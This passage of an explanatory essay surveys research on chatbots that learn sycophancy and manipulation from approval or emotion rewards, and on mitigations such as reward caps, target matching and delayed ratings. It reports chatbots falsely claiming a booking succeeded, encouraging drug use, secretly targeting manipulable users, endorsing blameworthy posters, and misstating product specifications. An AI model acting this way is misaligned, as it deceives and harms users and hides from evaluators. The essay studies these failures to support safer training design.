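In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to provide it.

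Only some real users would reward such replies, so the team also tested a mixed population. When just 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Because it behaved properly with everyone else, the problem would be hard to notice in an average across users.

A less extreme version of the problem occurred with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measured real approval but, again, not emotion.

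OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had tested each change separately and found it beneficial. Its account is an early assessment and doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed compared with other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

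*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a major form of reward hacking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the mechanism. As *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises it, if agreeable replies already tend to earn higher rewards, the reward model learns to treat agreement as a mark of quality, and training strengthens the tendency to agree. *Via Negativa* concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. Newer results suggest that the problem also depends on whose reactions the model learns from.

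### Chatbots and simulated feelings

RLVER trains a chatbot on a simulated user's final emotion score. The chatbot is instructed to improve a friend's mood or to bring the two of them closer. Wang and colleagues report that praise and "deep empathy" became much more common during training, while advice stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the best version moved from well below zero to about +4.

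They argue that the score resists reward hacking because the simulator works out each change of feeling in explicit steps. They also show that the chatbot did not succeed merely by writing more, but length is only one possible shortcut. Their "deep empathy" category includes telling a personal story that agrees with the user's view, and their praise category includes praising the user's actions. Counting how often the chatbot uses these strategies can't show whether the user deserved the agreement.

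*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan et al., 2026) tested released RLVER models on simulated users who lied, escalated conflicts or pressed for unconditional validation. The best model got a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. But judging by its replies, it was not significantly better than the untrained model at tracking the user's emotional state.

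In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, the most informative study so far, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They found that 24.6% of the user profiles in RLVER's training set fit this description. They trained the same base model in RLVER's environment and varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%.

They then tested each model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. Readers had blamed half of the posters. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

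Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate at 34% to 36%. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of users who sought validation raised the rate by about three percentage points according to one automated judge and four according to another. The first judge's trend implies that the model would endorse about half of these posters if half the users sought validation.

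The model might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might simply have become readier to endorse people. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues used a standard method from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of blamed posters it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes more between the two groups, and a lower c means it endorses people more readily. Before training, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, so d′ was about 0.69 and c was about 0.07.

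According to the first judge, raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 percentage points lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, by 0.12. The model could still tell the groups apart, but it applied a lower standard to everyone.

Asking for honesty made almost no difference. When posters at fault asked to be told if they were wrong, endorsement rose by 11 points, compared with 13 when they didn't ask. The people harmed therefore included those who had explicitly asked for honesty.

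This result is consistent with what Williams and colleagues found, although it looks like the reverse. Their chatbot could target users who were open to manipulation because it had clues about who they were, whereas RLVER's users hide what they want. When Zhang and colleagues stated the user's goal during training, the model endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to endorse the others. Better information about users concentrated the harm on some of them and did not make the model's verdicts depend more on who was at fault.

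Endorsement still rose when the team replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation, so the emotion score was not the main cause. The new rating had no criterion for agreement and did not consider the user's hidden goal. Among blamed posters who asked for honesty, training with 50% validation-seekers raised endorsement by 13 points with this rating and by 17 with the emotion score. The rater could see how users reacted, so their wish for validation probably influenced its ratings too.

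Other teams have released chatbots trained for empathy, and five of the six usable ones also endorsed such posters more often than their base models did. One RLVER model's endorsement rate rose by only 3 to 6 points, while Kardia-R1's rose from 30% to 64%. These models differ in data and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The controlled experiments used small models and simulated users, and Reddit readers can misjudge who is at fault. None of these chatbots learned from the measured emotions of real people, so it is not yet known whether a live emotional signal would have the same effect.

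Standard tests did not detect the change in any of the three cases. Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as before on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study showed no consistent change on tests of empathy or warmth. OpenAI's evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

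### Matching instead of maximising

An agent rewarded for matching a target level of emotion gains no extra reward by exceeding it. The rally agents that matched experts' arousal drove far better than the one that maximised it. *MICA* (2026) applies a similar idea to emotional support. It describes the user's remaining needs as a point with three coordinates and rewards replies that move it towards the origin, where the needs are fully met.

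The reward is the reduction in distance, so without discounting, the total depends only on where the conversation starts and ends. A chatbot therefore can't get more reward by upsetting someone and then comforting them.

A target prevents overshooting, but the target can still be a bad one. If a model judges that a user needs validation, validating them will reduce the distance to the target to zero. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the criteria change during a conversation and reports better results for both MICA and RLVER. It also warns that such a reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

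### Capping the reward

Limiting the reward for extreme results also helps in some settings. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several limits on a reward model trained on an AI system's preferences between chatbot replies, so the signal was simulated approval. In their own method, the reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers the new reply to one from the original model. If the two replies have the same score, the reward is 0.5. A lead of 2 points raises it to 0.88, a lead of 4 to 0.98, and a lead of 6 to 0.998, so further improvement earns less and less.

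The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained chatbot to the original one, after a correction for length.

| Treatment of the reward | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Z-score | 0.03% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% |
| Min-max | 67.0% |
| Fu and colleagues' method | 70.8% |

With no limit, the reward kept rising while the replies got much worse. Z-scores set no limit either. Clipping does set a limit but still failed, possibly because the program kept updating the mean, which let the limit rise with the rewards. Min-max scaling worked well here, despite its faults in comparing people.

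Capping each reward wouldn't have fixed the behaviour of the Affectively agents, because their rewards already lay between 0 and 1 and they could collect ordinary ones repeatedly. RLVER's score also has a maximum, and validation-seeking users can reach it by hearing what they want. A designer could instead cap the total by giving no further reward for an area the agent had already used, but the program would then have to recognise when two situations were the same.

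### Adding task goals and stated preferences

A task goal can stop an agent from earning all its reward through emotion. *EIBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, when the policy allows 14, and threatens to leave bad reviews. The untrained model kept repeating the policy, and the customer got angrier. A model trained on changes in the simulated customer's emotions acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was wrong, and offered a solution that the policy permitted, which the customer accepted. This is one illustrative case, but it shows that an agent can please someone without giving in.

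The Affectively blends show that a weighted sum can be unreliable, because enough arousal can make up for a score of zero. Multiplying arousal by score would prevent this. In Pirates, standing still would earn 0.83 × 0 = 0, while average human play would earn 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24. But an agent that can't yet score would get no reward to learn from, so it would need other guidance at first.

Adding more terms to the reward also creates risks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that each new component gives the system something else to exploit, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a new component can also weaken one that was working. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising unwarranted endorsement, but they don't recommend it because the results varied too much between training runs.

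Williams and colleagues mixed in safety examples until they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This made the chatbot look safer on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect than lying.

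Stated preferences help only if training makes the system act on them. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, a request for honesty had almost no effect. When users stated their goals during training, the model responded to those goals, including users' wish to be told they were right. A designer still has to decide which wishes an assistant should refuse.

### Asking people later

Delaying the judgement has produced the most promising results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on simulated customers' satisfaction, which again is approval, not emotion. When customers rated the assistants immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One assistant falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

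In the alternative method, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the simulated customer then gives a rating. The assistant can influence what a customer expects, but exaggerating a product's qualities doesn't improve the simulated outcome.

The team then tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 real people. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the assistant from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Real value was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price at which the buyer could have met their requirements, divided by the price they paid.

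| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how immediate feelings can mislead. People were equally satisfied with both assistants at the end of the conversation, although one had served them much worse.

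A buyer can soon find out whether a television has the right resolution, but the effects of advice about a marriage may take years to appear, and a simulator would have to predict them. Collecting ratings too soon can also reward harm. In one of Williams and colleagues' scenarios, simulated users who followed bad advice, such as to try smoking, enjoyed the experience and then gave the chatbot higher ratings, so it learned to encourage them.

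Reflection is also a weaker safeguard when the system has changed the person who reflects. If a chatbot persuades someone to drop a friend, that person may still be glad a year later, and a follow-up survey would then record the persuasion as a success.
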